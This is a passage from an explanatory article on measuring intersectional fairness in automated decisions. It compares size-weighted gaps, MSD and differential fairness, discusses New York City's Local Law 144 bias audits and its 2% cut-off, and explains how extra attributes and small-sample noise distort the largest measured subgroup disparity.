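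$$\left| P(g \mid D=1) - P(g \mid D=0) \right| = \frac{p_g \left| r_g - \bar r \right|}{\bar r\,(1-\bar r)}.$$

The numerator is the size-weighted gap. The denominator is the same for every subgroup, so the same subgroup is always worst under both measures. For model A the denominator is $0.52 \times 0.48 = 0.2496$, and $0.032/0.2496$ is 0.128, as before.

The weighted gap and MSD can differ widely when approvals are rare. Model B, which approves 16.3% of applicants, has a largest weighted gap of 0.0148, less than half of model A's, but its MSD of 0.108 is not much below model A's 0.128. If a foundation funds 2% of applicants and nobody from a subgroup that makes up half the applicants, the weighted gap is 0.01, which looks negligible, but the MSD is 0.51. For scarce goods, MSD is much safer to show to someone who will not consider the overall rate.

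Němeček and colleagues place MSD between two other measures of distance:

$$\text{largest difference for one cell} \;\le\; \text{MSD} \;\le\; \text{total variation distance}.$$

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences over all cells. Equivalently, it is the largest difference in share for any collection of cells. Every cell is a subgroup, and every subgroup is a collection of cells, so the largest difference for a single cell is at most the largest for a subgroup, which is at most the total variation distance. Three of the classifiers already described show how these measures can be equal or differ.

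| | Largest difference for one cell | MSD | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.128 | 0.128 | 0.128 |
| Selects every man and no woman | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Checkerboard | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

All three agree for model A because white men are the only cell with a larger share of the approvals than of the refusals. When a classifier selects only men, each of the two male cells holds half of the approvals, so the full difference appears in the marginal group of all men but not in either cell. For the checkerboard, the full difference appears only for "Black men or white women", which is a collection of cells but not a subgroup. Total variation therefore always captures the full difference, but the data needed to estimate it can grow exponentially with the number of attributes, which is why Němeček and colleagues accept the weaker measure.

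### Arguments for and against the weight

The statistical argument for weighting is that small subgroups have unreliable rates. If a subgroup has ten members in a dataset of 10,000, changing one decision moves its selection rate by 10 percentage points but its weighted gap by at most about 0.0001. Weighting therefore prevents noise from small subgroups from dominating the maximum. Kearns and colleagues present their definition largely in these terms. In their view, an auditor has to be able to overlook both very small groups and very small gaps, and the single parameter $\gamma$ controls how much of each can be overlooked.

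A gap can also be weighted by size on moral grounds, because a harm to more people is a bigger harm. Molina and Loiseau make this argument in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, although their own main definition does not weight gaps by size. They ask whether a decision maker should give up predictive accuracy to guarantee fairness to every conceivable subgroup, including kinds of client that a company will almost never meet. They suggest that an algorithm discriminating against one person in a thousand is arguably fair "to an extent", and that it may be possible to compensate that person directly. They add that the assessment should change if the mix of clients changes.

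They object that weighting permits very high unfairness towards tiny subgroups, the opposite of what most people want from an intersectional measure. Foulds and colleagues object for the same reason, and they list protecting minorities among the conditions a definition should meet, since discrimination often affects minorities most. They give the example of a classifier that selects 80% of a majority and 10% of a minority. The minority's weighted gap is 0.175 when it makes up half of the population, 0.063 at a tenth and 0.007 at a hundredth, although its members have the same 10% chance of selection in each case. The $\epsilon$ of differential fairness stays at $\ln 8$, about 2.08, whatever the minority's size.

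The same tendency appears in real data. In a US census dataset, Foulds and colleagues found that a group's weighted gap generally rose with its size. The measure takes only the largest weighted gap, so a small minority will rarely affect it directly. Foulds and colleagues argue that the measure does not express what intersectional scholars were asking for, though they do not dismiss it as a notion of fairness. They also acknowledge that dropping the weight loses the guarantee that a figure calculated on a sample will hold for the population.

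The General Motors layoffs suggest that a subgroup's gap should not count in proportion to its size. Black women made up about 1.8% of the plant's employees, and all but one of them lost their jobs. Even if the company had laid off nobody else, the gap for Black women, weighted by their share of employees, could not have exceeded 0.018, so an auditor with a tolerance of 0.02 would have passed the layoffs.

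Statistical uncertainty is also a weak reason to weight a subgroup's gap by its share of the population, because the reliability of the subgroup's rate depends on how many of its members are observed. In a dataset of 10 million people, a subgroup with a 0.1% share has 10,000 members. Its selection rate is known to within about one percentage point, yet weighting by share still multiplies its gap by 0.001. Uncertainty is a good reason to print a margin of error beside a small subgroup's gap, but it does not justify a reduction that stays the same however many people are observed.

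The remaining argument is moral, and it depends on what the audit is for. An agency deciding where a correction would reach the most people can use the weighted gap, expressed clearly as the number of loans gained or lost. But a person asking whether a lender treated her fairly has no reason to care how many others share her sex, race and age. Němeček and colleagues use size-weighted measures throughout their 2026 paper, but they too concede that neglecting subgroups with little data makes the approach inadequate as a remedy for intersectional bias. They defend it more modestly, arguing that it is still worth checking every subgroup an auditor can check.

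### Minimum sizes and New York City's Local Law 144

A minimum-size cut-off is a compromise that counts gaps in full for subgroups that meet the threshold and ignores gaps for smaller ones. It protects medium-sized minorities much better than weighting does. For example, Black women are 10% of applicants, so their 22-point gap under model A would count in full with any cut-off up to 10%. But the smallest groups lose even the small influence that weighting leaves them, and with a 2% cut-off, a group whose share rises from 1.9% to 2.1% goes from being ignored to counting in full.

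New York City has put such a cut-off into law. Local Law 144 of 2021 bars employers and employment agencies from using an automated employment decision tool, such as software that ranks CVs, unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection gives the details in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those made by people.

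For each category of applicants, the auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is the category's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any category. If the tool gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of the category that scores above the overall median. The auditor must do this separately for the sexes, for seven racial and ethnic categories, and for the 14 combinations of the two. The lowest ratio among the 14 is the min-max ratio for cells of sex and race. The city's requirement goes further than the federal four-fifths guidelines, though it sets no minimum ratio.

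The final version of the rule, which followed two rounds of public comment, added the cut-off. An auditor "may exclude" from the impact ratios any category with less than 2% of the data. Mufson, Moss and Lamm (2023), in *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers*, describe this as consistent with the federal guidelines. The published summary must still give the auditor's reason for excluding a category, the number of applicants in it and their selection rate, so a reader can work out the missing ratio.

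In the rule's worked example of 2,571 applicants, the cut-off changes the result. White men have the highest selection rate, 52.2%. Native American or Alaska Native women have the lowest, 41.2%, which gives an impact ratio of 0.789. That is the only ratio below four-fifths, and it belongs to a cell of 17 people, 0.7% of the data. If the auditor leaves the cell out, the lowest remaining ratio is 0.806, for Black men, and the tool passes a four-fifths test it would otherwise fail.

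Neither result is clearly right. The tool selected 7 of the 17 women. If it had selected one more, their rate would have been 47.1% and their ratio 0.90. The failure therefore depends on a single decision, and a cut-off is meant to prevent such results. But if the tool does disadvantage these women, an audit this small is unlikely to establish it, and the headline figure after the exclusion shows no sign of it.

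The same 14 cells produce three different answers if the auditor measures gaps from the overall selection rate of 47.5%.

| Treatment of size | Cell with the largest result | Applicants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every gap counts in full | Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 6.4 points below the overall rate |
| Gap multiplied by share | White men | 412 | 0.0075 (4.7 points above the overall rate) |
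| Cells under 2% left out | Black men | 226 | 5.5 points below the overall rate |

A percentage is also a poor test of whether a group is large enough to measure, and a minimum number of people would work better. In the DCWP's second example, which has only 168 applicants, 2% is 3.4 people, so the four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men stay in. Three of them score above the median, and their 75% is the joint highest rate, against which the example measures everyone else. At the other extreme, NYU Langone Health, a hospital system, reported receiving 368,536 applications in one financial year in its comments on the draft rule, which appear on DCWP's page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*. An auditor could leave out a category with more than 7,000 of those applications, even though that is enough to estimate its selection rate to within about a percentage point.

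In practice, the 2% cut-off has mostly affected Indigenous applicants. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every Local Law 144 audit they could find up to early November 2024, 116 in all. They report that the cut-off frequently left Native Hawaiian or Other Pacific Islander applicants and American Indian or Alaska Native applicants without an impact ratio. Of the audits, 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, and none by sex alone.

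Missing data made the ratios for the smallest groups even less certain. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far each group's ratio could move if all the unidentified applicants belonged to that group. They consider that assumption unlikely, but it shows how uncertain some of the ratios are. The two Indigenous categories often had very few identified applicants or none, so even a small number of unknowns meant the true ratio could be almost anything.

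The rule took effect on July 5, 2023, and the city's page still lists it as adopted. The city wrote the impact ratio and the 2% provision into its own rule, so the expected withdrawal of the federal guidelines would not by itself remove them. Enforcement has been weak. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they wrote. According to *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, the New York State Comptroller's December 2025 audit of the department's work up to June 2025 called its enforcement "ineffective". The department had found one problem in 32 published bias audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. When the staff called the city's 311 helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department.

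The department has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and it can seek penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. Another law firm expects it to be tougher under Sam Levine, who became commissioner in 2026 after leading consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) cites a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

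## What adding a protected attribute does to the subgroups and to the maximum

Suppose an auditor who has checked a model by sex, race and age adds disability, and then religion. The model and the applicants stay the same, but there are many more subgroups and most of them are smaller. The largest gap cannot fall under most of the unweighted measures, though the size-weighted gap can, depending on which subgroups the auditor includes.

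### Counting cells and subgroups

A cell takes one value from every attribute, so if there are $d$ attributes and attribute $j$ has $k_j$ values, the number of cells is the product of the value counts. A subgroup can also leave an attribute open, which gives each attribute one extra option. Leaving every attribute open describes the whole population, so that case comes off the total:

$$\text{cells} = k_1 k_2 \cdots k_d, \qquad \text{subgroups} = (k_1+1)(k_2+1)\cdots(k_d+1) - 1.$$

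With 10,000 people, the auditor's figures are as follows.

| Attributes (number of values) | Cells | Subgroups | Average people per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex (2), race (5), age (4) | 40 | 89 | 250 |
| The same plus disability (2) | 80 | 269 | 125 |
| The same plus religion (6) | 480 | 1,889 | 21 |

To get back to an average of 250 people per cell after adding religion, the auditor would need data on 120,000 people.

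The broader subgroups stay much larger than the cells. Adding religion leaves all 269 earlier subgroups unchanged (a subgroup of 5,000 women still has 5,000 members) and creates 1,620 new ones that specify a religion. With five attributes, each person belongs to only one cell but to 31 subgroups, one for each choice of one or more attributes to specify. The average subgroup therefore has about 164 members, roughly eight times as many as the average cell.

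If every attribute has two values, there are $2^d$ cells and $3^d - 1$ subgroups. Ten such attributes give 1,024 cells and 59,048 subgroups. Twenty give about a million cells and 3.5 billion subgroups.

Opinions differ on how many attributes an audit must handle. Molina and Loiseau say that discrimination is typically prohibited on 10 to 20 attributes. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) warns that audits in Europe may have to account for several thousand subgroups. Foulds and colleagues expect their measure to cover only about 4 to 32 subgroups in most uses, because two or three attributes already give a fuller picture than one.

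### Cells in real data

Average cell sizes understate the problem because real groups differ in size and their shares multiply. Suppose that of the 10,000 people, 2% belong to one racial group, 1% to one religion and 15% to one age band, 10% are disabled, and half are women. If these characteristics are independent, the cell that combines all five has an expected size of 0.015 people.

Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness*, counted the cells in Adult, an extract from 1994 US census data that researchers often use to test fairness methods. They coded nationality as US or other.

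| Attributes | Median cell | Smallest cell |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 14,719 | 9,216 |
| Gender, nationality | 5,195 | 963 |
| Gender, nationality, race | 172 | 5 |

After the third attribute, the average cell still has well over 1,000 people, but half of the cells have about 172 or fewer.

*Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provides an extreme case, using 18 two-valued attributes on a dataset of 1,994 American communities. These attributes define 262,144 possible cells, but only 1,180 contain any records, and 1,175 of those contain at most 19. The records describe places instead of people, and many of the attributes are closely related measures of immigration, so records from a survey of individuals would be spread across the cells differently. Even so, 1,994 records of any kind can fill at most 1,994 cells.

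Even very large datasets can contain too few people to calculate the measure. Molina and Loiseau trained a classifier to predict poverty using 2,458,285 records from the 1990 US census. When they included all the protected attributes they had identified, some combinations of cell and prediction contained nobody, so they could not calculate the measure. They instead used sets of eight attributes for which every combination had at least one person.

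### Why the unweighted maximum cannot fall

Adding an attribute splits each cell $g$ into parts. Let $q_b$ be the share of the cell's members in part $b$, and $r_{gb}$ that part's selection rate. The cell's own rate is then

$$r_g = \sum_b q_b\, r_{gb}, \qquad \sum_b q_b = 1.$$

Because $r_g$ is a weighted average of the rates in the parts of $g$, at least one part has a rate of $r_g$ or higher, and at least one has a rate of $r_g$ or lower. This holds for the best-treated and worst-treated cells, so the highest rate cannot fall and the lowest cannot rise. The largest pairwise difference therefore cannot shrink, and the min-max ratio cannot improve.

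Adding a protected attribute also cannot shrink the largest gap between a subgroup's rate and the overall rate. The overall rate stays the same because the people and the decisions are the same. When a subgroup is split, at least one of its parts has a rate at least as far from the overall rate, in the same direction.

Model A, the imaginary lender, approves 52% of its 1,000 applicants. It approves 56.7% of men and 45% of women, so the largest gap from the overall rate by sex alone is 7 percentage points. Adding race raises the largest gap to 22 points, because the rate for Black women is 30%. Suppose the lender approves 24 of the 60 Black women under 40 and 6 of the 40 aged 40 or over. Their rates are 40% and 15%, so the combined rate is still 30%, but adding age raises the largest gap to at least 37 points. If approval rates did not vary by age within any subgroup defined by race and sex,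 the largest gap would stay at 22 points.

The proof concerns true rates, but it also holds for the raw rates in a fixed sample. In a sample, chance alone will raise the measured maximum as the subgroups get smaller.

Several common variations on the measure break the guarantee:

- **Comparing each cell with its complement.** For the classifier that selects every man and no woman, splitting each sex in half cuts the largest gap from 100 points to 67.
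- **Giving every cell equal weight in the reference.** The reference can then move when an attribute is added, and the largest gap can shrink as a result.
- **Leaving out small cells.** With a 5% cut-off, the 40 older Black women disappear from model A's audit because they are 4% of applicants. If age makes no difference in the other cells, the largest remaining gap is 12 points, down from 22 before the auditor added age.
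- **Smoothing the counts.** Suppose a lender approves 0 of 10 people in one cell and 10 of 10 in another. Adding one imaginary approval and one imaginary refusal to each cell gives rates of 1/12 and 11/12, a ratio of 11. If a new attribute splits both cells into fives, the smoothed rates are 1/7 and 6/7, and the ratio drops to 6.

The cut-off is probably the most serious of these in practice, because an auditor who adds attributes to be thorough can end up hiding the worst-treated group.

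### Which rates the proof covers

The proof works for any rate that is an average over people, including true and false positive rates, accuracy and average scores. Only the weights $q_b$ change. For a true positive rate, $q_b$ is the part's share of the cell's qualified people, and a part with no qualified people is left out of the average.

It does not work for AUC, a common measure of how well a model ranks people. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen qualified person scores higher than a randomly chosen unqualified one. A group's AUC therefore depends partly on pairs whose members come from different parts of the group, and calculating AUC separately for each part leaves these pairs out.

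Suppose a model scores four women. The two Black women score 0.3 (qualified) and 0.2 (unqualified), and the two white women score 0.9 (qualified) and 0.8 (unqualified). The model ranks the qualified woman first within each race, so both subgroups have an AUC of 1. Among all four women, it correctly ranks three of the four pairs of a qualified and an unqualified woman, because the qualified Black woman scores below the unqualified white woman. The AUC for women is therefore 0.75. If the AUC for men is 1, adding race to the audit makes a gap of 0.25 between the sexes disappear. An auditor who uses AUC therefore has to check the broader groups separately.

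### Why the size-weighted maximum can fall

When a new attribute splits a cell with population share $p_g$, the parts divide the cell's size-weighted gap among themselves:

$$p_g\,(r_g - \bar r) = \sum_b p_{gb}\,(r_{gb} - \bar r).$$

If the added attribute has $k$ values, splits each subgroup into equal parts, and makes no difference to anyone's treatment, each part has $1/k$ of the subgroup's original weighted gap. The largest weighted gap therefore also falls to $1/k$ of its previous value, although every applicant gets the same decision as before. Adding one attribute with $k$ values cannot reduce the maximum further, because at least one of the $k$ parts must have at least $1/k$ of the original gap.

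Kim and colleagues give an example with four cells of ten people each. The classifier selects nine people in each of the two cells with one value of the first attribute, and one person in each of the two cells with the other value. The overall rate is 50%, so every cell has a weighted gap of $0.25 \times 0.4 = 0.1$. They compare this with the unweighted gap of 0.4 for the first attribute alone. Weighted by group size, that gap is $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$, so adding the second attribute halves the weighted gap.

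In a larger population with the same rates, each further irrelevant attribute would halve the largest disparity again, to 0.05 with three attributes and 0.025 with four. A lender with a tolerance of 0.03 could therefore pass just by recording more attributes of its applicants.

The solution is to include every subgroup, not just the cells. The subgroups from before the split then stay in the family, and the maximum over a larger family cannot be smaller than the maximum over part of it. In the example, the first attribute alone still contributes its 0.2 however many others the auditor adds. The same change restores the guarantee for comparisons with the complement and for AUC. However, it leaves more subgroups to compare, 1,889 instead of 480 in the auditor's case.

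In the real datasets that Foulds and colleagues examined, the falls were small. On COMPAS, a dataset about a tool that predicts reoffending, the largest weighted gap was 0.0656 for gender and 0.0604 for gender and race together. On Adult, they calculated differential fairness ($\epsilon$) and the largest weighted gap for every combination of three attributes:

| Attributes | $\epsilon$ | Largest weighted gap |
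|---|---|---|
| Nationality | 0.218 | 0.0045 |
| Race | 0.919 | 0.0128 |
| Gender | 1.027 | 0.0434 |
| Gender, nationality | 1.151 | 0.0431 |
| Race, nationality | 1.153 | 0.0163 |
| Race, gender | 1.751 | 0.0451 |
| Race, gender, nationality | 1.975 | 0.0455 |

Adding nationality to gender slightly lowers the weighted gap. Adding race to gender barely changes the weighted gap but raises $\epsilon$ from 1.027 to 1.751.

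### From cells to broader groups, but not back

Foulds and colleagues prove that if a classifier is $\epsilon$-differentially fair for the subgroups formed by a set of attributes, it is also $\epsilon$-differentially fair for the subgroups formed by any subset of those attributes. A lender that meets the limit for sex, race and nationality together also meets it for sex alone, or for sex and nationality.

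The proof uses the weighted average again. For each outcome, the highest rate in any broader group is at most the highest rate in any cell, and the lowest is at least the lowest in any cell. The difference between the logarithms of the highest and lowest rates is therefore no larger across the broader groups than across the cells. An auditor who uses this measure needs to check only the 480 cells, not the other 1,409 subgroups.

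The theorem holds even when a disparity within the cells reverses in the broader groups. In the imaginary university from the same paper, applicants of gender A have a higher admission rate than those of gender B within each of the two races, but a lower rate overall (78.0% against 82.6%). This is Simpson's paradox, which arises here because about three-quarters of the gender A applicants belong to the race with the lower admission rate. Combining the races reverses which gender seems to be at a disadvantage, but it cannot produce a larger disparity than the one across the cells. The $\epsilon$ is 0.233 for gender and 0.867 for race, compared with 1.511 for the cells.

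The converse fails, because the classifier that selects only Black men and white women has an $\epsilon$ of 0 for each attribute but an infinite $\epsilon$ for the cells. Molina and Loiseau give a less extreme example, with four equal-sized cells and rates of 25%, 75%, 75% and 25%. Each attribute alone has an $\epsilon$ of 0, but the cells have an $\epsilon$ of $\ln 3$, about 1.10.

Checking every pair of attributes can still miss disparities between cells. Suppose three two-valued attributes divide a population into eight equal cells, and a classifier selects people who have an odd number of these characteristics: being a woman, being Black and being over 40. The selection rate is 50% in all 18 subgroups defined by one or two attributes, but it is 100% in four cells and 0% in the other four. The same construction works for any number of attributes. Without further assumptions, equal rates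 in all the broader groups therefore put no limit on the differences between cells.

### Estimating the cells from single attributes

Rates for groups defined by a single attribute are easy to estimate because those groups are large. Molina and Loiseau therefore asked what assumptions would let an auditor work out the intersectional disparity from those rates. Their measure is the same as the $\epsilon$ of differential fairness.

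The simplest result is for approvals alone. It needs two assumptions: that the protected attributes are independent of one another among all applicants, and that they are also independent among the people approved. Bayes' rule then gives the approval rate of a cell with values $a_1, \dots, a_d$ as

$$P(D=1 \mid a_1,\dots,a_d) = \bar r \prod_{k=1}^{d} \frac{P(D=1 \mid a_k)}{\bar r}.$$

Each attribute raises or lowers the overall rate by its own factor, and the factors multiply. Suppose a lender approves 40% of applicants, with rates of 50% for men, 30% for women, 48% for white people and 32% for Black people. Multiplying the overall rate by these factors gives 60% for white men and $0.40 \times 0.75 \times 0.80 = 24\%$ for Black women. The ratio between them is 2.5, the product of the ratios for sex (1.67) and race (1.5). On the logarithmic scale, the $\epsilon$ for the subgroups is the sum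 of the $\epsilon$ values for the single attributes.

If ten attributes each just pass the four-fifths rule and their effects multiply, the lowest subgroup selection rate is $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%, of the highest. This alone is a good reason not to rely on the largest single-attribute disparity.

The full measure also covers refusals, so the attributes must also be independent among the people refused. The $\epsilon$ for the cells is then the larger of two sums, one for approvals and one for refusals. Molina and Loiseau acknowledge that these conditions are too strong to expect in practice.

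For a yes-or-no decision, these conditions can hold only if at most one attribute is related to the decision, in which case there is nothing to add up. Suppose men and white people are both overrepresented among those approved, and therefore both underrepresented among those refused. If sex and race are independent within each of these two groups, then men are more likely than women to be white among all applicants. This contradicts the assumption that sex and race are independent among all applicants. The version for approvals alone is therefore much more useful for yes-or-no decisions.

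### A bound without independence

Molina and Loiseau also have a result that does not assume independence, but it allows exceptions. Pick a decision at random, then pick two people independently from those who received it, and compare the rates of their cells. For any chosen $\delta$, the logarithm of the ratio is at most

$$\max_y \sum_{k=1}^{d} m_k(y) \;+\; \frac{2\sqrt{2}\,s^*}{\sqrt{\delta}}$$

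with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $m_k(y)$ is the largest logarithm of a ratio between two values of attribute $k$ for outcome $y$, so the first term is the sum from the independent case.

The second term is a penalty for dependence. To find $s^*$, the auditor divides each cell's share of the population by the share it would have if the attributes were independent, and takes the logarithm. The standard deviation of this quantity across the population is $\sigma$. The same calculation within the approved and refused groups gives $\sigma_D$, and

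$$s^* = \left(\sigma^{2/3} + \sigma_D^{2/3}\right)^{3/2}.$$

If the independence conditions hold, $s^*$ is 0 and the penalty disappears. The advantage is that the error in estimating $s^*$ depends on the size of the whole sample, not on the number of people in each cell.

The penalty is usually large. With $\delta = 0.1$, it is about 8.9 times $s^*$, so an $s^*$ of just 0.1 multiplies the permitted ratio by 2.4, and an $s^*$ of 0.5 multiplies it by almost 90. In the example with rates of 25% and 75%, $s^*$ is 0.476, and the bound permits a ratio of about 70 when the true ratio is 3. The penalty grows without limit as $\delta$, the share of exceptions, approaches 0, so the bound is not useful for covering every cell at once unless $s^*$ is 0. The bound is loose partly because it uses Chebyshev's inequality, which makes no assumption about the shape of a distribution and so must hold for the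 worst one.

Molina and Loiseau tested the method on 12 sets of eight attributes from the 1990 census, with $\delta$ at 0.1. The bound was far above the true value, and they concede that their bounds "are not very effective". The sum of the single-attribute figures without the penalty was reasonably close to the true intersectional figure on average, but it comes with no guarantee. In artificial data where they drew the probability of each combination of cell and decision at random, the differences between cells averaged out within the marginal groups, so the sum was close to 0 however unequal the cells were.

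Their most practical suggestion is to merge some attributes. An auditor with too little data for all the cells might have enough to treat sex and race as one attribute with ten values, which captures any interaction between them. Their algorithm starts with separate attributes and repeatedly merges the pair that gives the lowest $s^*$, as long as every merged group contains people with each outcome. As the sample grows, the algorithm can merge more attributes, and the estimate approaches the true figure for the cells. This seems a sensible compromise, though the estimate can still miss a disparity involving attributes that remain separate.

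### Comparing scores from different sets of attributes

The $\epsilon$ for Adult ranges from 0.218 for nationality alone to 1.975 for all three attributes. The data is the same, so the ninefold difference comes entirely from the choice of attributes. Foulds and colleagues therefore treat a difference between two values of $\epsilon$ as meaningful only when both are computed for the same protected attributes.

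The number of categories matters for the same reason. Splitting four age bands into eight divides the cells just as a new attribute would, and merging categories reverses the effect. Foulds and colleagues merged Native American people with the "other" category in their study of Adult because both had very few records. Merging is a reasonable way to handle sparse data, but it can only lower the raw $\epsilon$ or leave it unchanged.

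If a regulator ranks companies by their largest unweighted gap, a company that audits only sex has an advantage over one that audits sex, race and disability. If the regulator adds a category to its rules, scores may get worse across an industry even though no model has changed. If the regulator instead uses size-weighted gaps over the cells alone, companies gain by adding attributes that make no difference.

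Results for different sets of attributes can still be compared in one case. Suppose the largest pairwise difference is 10 points for model X by sex, race and age, and 15 points for model Y by sex alone. Model X's largest difference by sex alone can be at most 10 points, and model Y's by all three attributes must be at least 15. Model X is therefore fairer on either set, provided that both figures are calculated from true rates and both audits use the same categories for sex. If the figure were 15 points for X and 10 for Y, an auditor would have to recalculate both on the same attributes to tell which model was fairer.

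## Sampling noise in small subgroups and how estimates correct for it

Auditors usually have to estimate a subgroup's rate from a sample, where chance makes some estimates too high and others too low. The subgroup with the largest observed gap is often one whose estimate is far off, so that gap tends to overstate the largest true gap, especially when subgroups are small. Dropping small subgroups risks understating the largest true gap instead, because the audit may miss a real disparity.

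### Why the largest observed gap is too large

Suppose ten two-valued attributes divide 51,200 applicants into 1,024 cells of 50 people, and every applicant has a 50% chance of a loan. There is no disparity to find, but few cells will have exactly 25 approvals. The standard error of an estimated rate is roughly the typical size of its chance error. For a true rate $r$ and $n$ people, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{50}} \approx 0.071.$$

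Any one cell has only about a 0.7% chance of a gap of 20 percentage points or more, but across 1,024 cells about seven such gaps are likely, and the largest averages about 24 points. The lowest observed rate will typically be around 27% and the highest around 73%. A lender that treats every cell alike therefore gets a min-max ratio of about 0.38, far below the four-fifths threshold.

If $m$ cells each have a standard error of $\sigma$ and no true gap, the expected largest gap is at most

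$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln 2m}.$$

In the example this is $0.071 \times 3.9$, or about 0.28. To derive the bound, count each cell's error twice, once with its own sign and once reversed, so that the largest gap is the largest of $2m$ numbers $x_i$. For any $t > 0$,

$$e^{\,t\,E[\max x_i]} \;\le\; E\!\left[e^{\,t \max x_i}\right] \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{2m} E\!\left[e^{\,t x_i}\right] \;\le\; 2m\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}.$$

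The left-hand inequality holds because the exponential function is convex, the middle one because the largest of several positive numbers is at most their sum, and the right-hand one because errors of this kind have thin tails. Taking logarithms and choosing the best $t$ gives the bound, which holds even if the errors in different cells are not independent. For true rates other than 50%, $0.5/\sqrt{n}$ is a safe value for $\sigma$.

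Dividing the same 51,200 people by more attributes has this effect:

| Two-valued attributes | Cells | People per cell | Standard error (points) | Bound on expected largest gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 12,800 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 32 | 1,600 | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| 7 | 128 | 400 | 2.5 | 8.3 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 50 | 7.1 | 27.6 |

Most of the increase comes from the shrinking cells. From the top row to the bottom row, the standard error grows 16-fold, while the factor for the number of cells, $\sqrt{2\ln 2m}$, nearly doubles.

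Testing each cell separately has the same problem, called multiple testing. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about 51 of the 1,024 cells, all of them wrongly. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. But the auditor can then conclude that the approval rate in a cell of 50 people differs from 50% only if 10 or fewer, or 40 or more, are approved. If one cell's true rate were 30%, this test would detect the difference only about 8% of the time.

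### Subtracting the noise from the variance

Lum, Zhang and Bower showed in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) that the upward bias also affects measures other than the maximum. They examined six summaries of group differences, including the largest pairwise difference, the ratio of the highest rate to the lowest, the largest gap from the average and the variance. In simulations, they divided 5,000 people into 5 to 150 equal groups, and all six summaries were too high on average. A model assessed across 40 languages will therefore tend to look less fair than the same model assessed across 15 age groups, even if its true performance varies equally in both cases.

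Lum and colleagues correct the variance because its bias has a simple formula:

$$E[\text{observed variance}] = \text{true variance} + \text{average squared standard error}.$$

The auditor estimates the last term from the data and subtracts it, setting any negative result to zero. In the example with 1,024 cells, the observed variance and the squared standard error both average about 0.005, so the difference is about zero.

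A common way to put a margin of error on the result is the bootstrap, which imitates new samples by drawing repeatedly from the existing data with replacement. Each draw adds more noise to the noise already in the data, so Lum and colleagues subtract both. They tested this on 100 groups averaging 50 people each. When the groups had identical true performance, 95% intervals without the second subtraction never contained the true variance in 1,000 simulations, but with it they did more than 99% of the time. When performance differed and the groups were of equal size, the intervals contained the true variance 15.4% of the time with no correction, 67.6% with one subtraction and 94.9% with two.

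The correction can change an audit's conclusion. On the Adult census data, the uncorrected intervals indicated that a classifier's true positive rate varied by race and by age. The corrected intervals included zero, so equal performance remained possible.

This method's main limitation is that it corrects the variance and not the largest gap. It cannot identify the worst-treated cell, and it can easily miss a disparity confined to one cell. If the lender refused everyone in one of the 1,024 cells, the true variance would rise by only about 0.00024, which is roughly the size of the chance error in the variance estimate.

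### Subgroups that drop out of the audit

The bias towards large gaps gives auditors a reason to leave out small cells, which are sometimes missing from the data anyway. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) describes a sample of 5,000 patients with diabetes. The sample included 2,689 women, 620 of them over 80, but only 6 of those 620 were Hispanic. Of the 32 groups defined by sex, age and race, eight had fewer than 10 patients and nearly half had fewer than 25. Herlihy and colleagues note that analysts usually exclude such groups or merge them into a category like "other", which may combine people whom the system treats very differently.

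Empty subgroups are a worse problem than small ones because they have no rate to report. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) has no results for Asian women under 25 or Native American women under 25 in the COMPAS reoffending data because the dataset contained none. The largest gap found in an audit of this data therefore doesn't reflect how a model would treat these women.

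Error rates are estimated from fewer people than selection rates, because each error rate uses only people with a particular true outcome. If 10% of patients in a subgroup return to hospital within 30 days, a sample of six has a 53% chance of including no one who returned, and the subgroup's false negative rate then can't be measured. A small subgroup can also look fair by chance. If a model wrongly refuses 20% of the qualified people in a subgroup, an auditor who sees five of them has a 33% chance of finding no wrongful refusals.

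### Smoothing the counts

Foulds and colleagues keep small cells in the audit but smooth their rates. If a cell has $N$ people, $N_y$ of whom receive outcome $y$, and there are $k$ possible outcomes, the smoothed rate is

$$\frac{N_y + \alpha}{N + k\alpha}.$$

Smoothing amounts to adding $\alpha$ imaginary people with each outcome to every cell. Suppose a lender approves 2 of the 10 applicants in a cell. With $\alpha = 1$, the cell's approval rate moves from 20% to $3/12$, or 25%. In a cell with 1,000 applicants and 200 approvals, the rate moves only from 20% to 20.06%. Smoothing also keeps the ratio between two cells' approval rates finite when one cell has no approvals.

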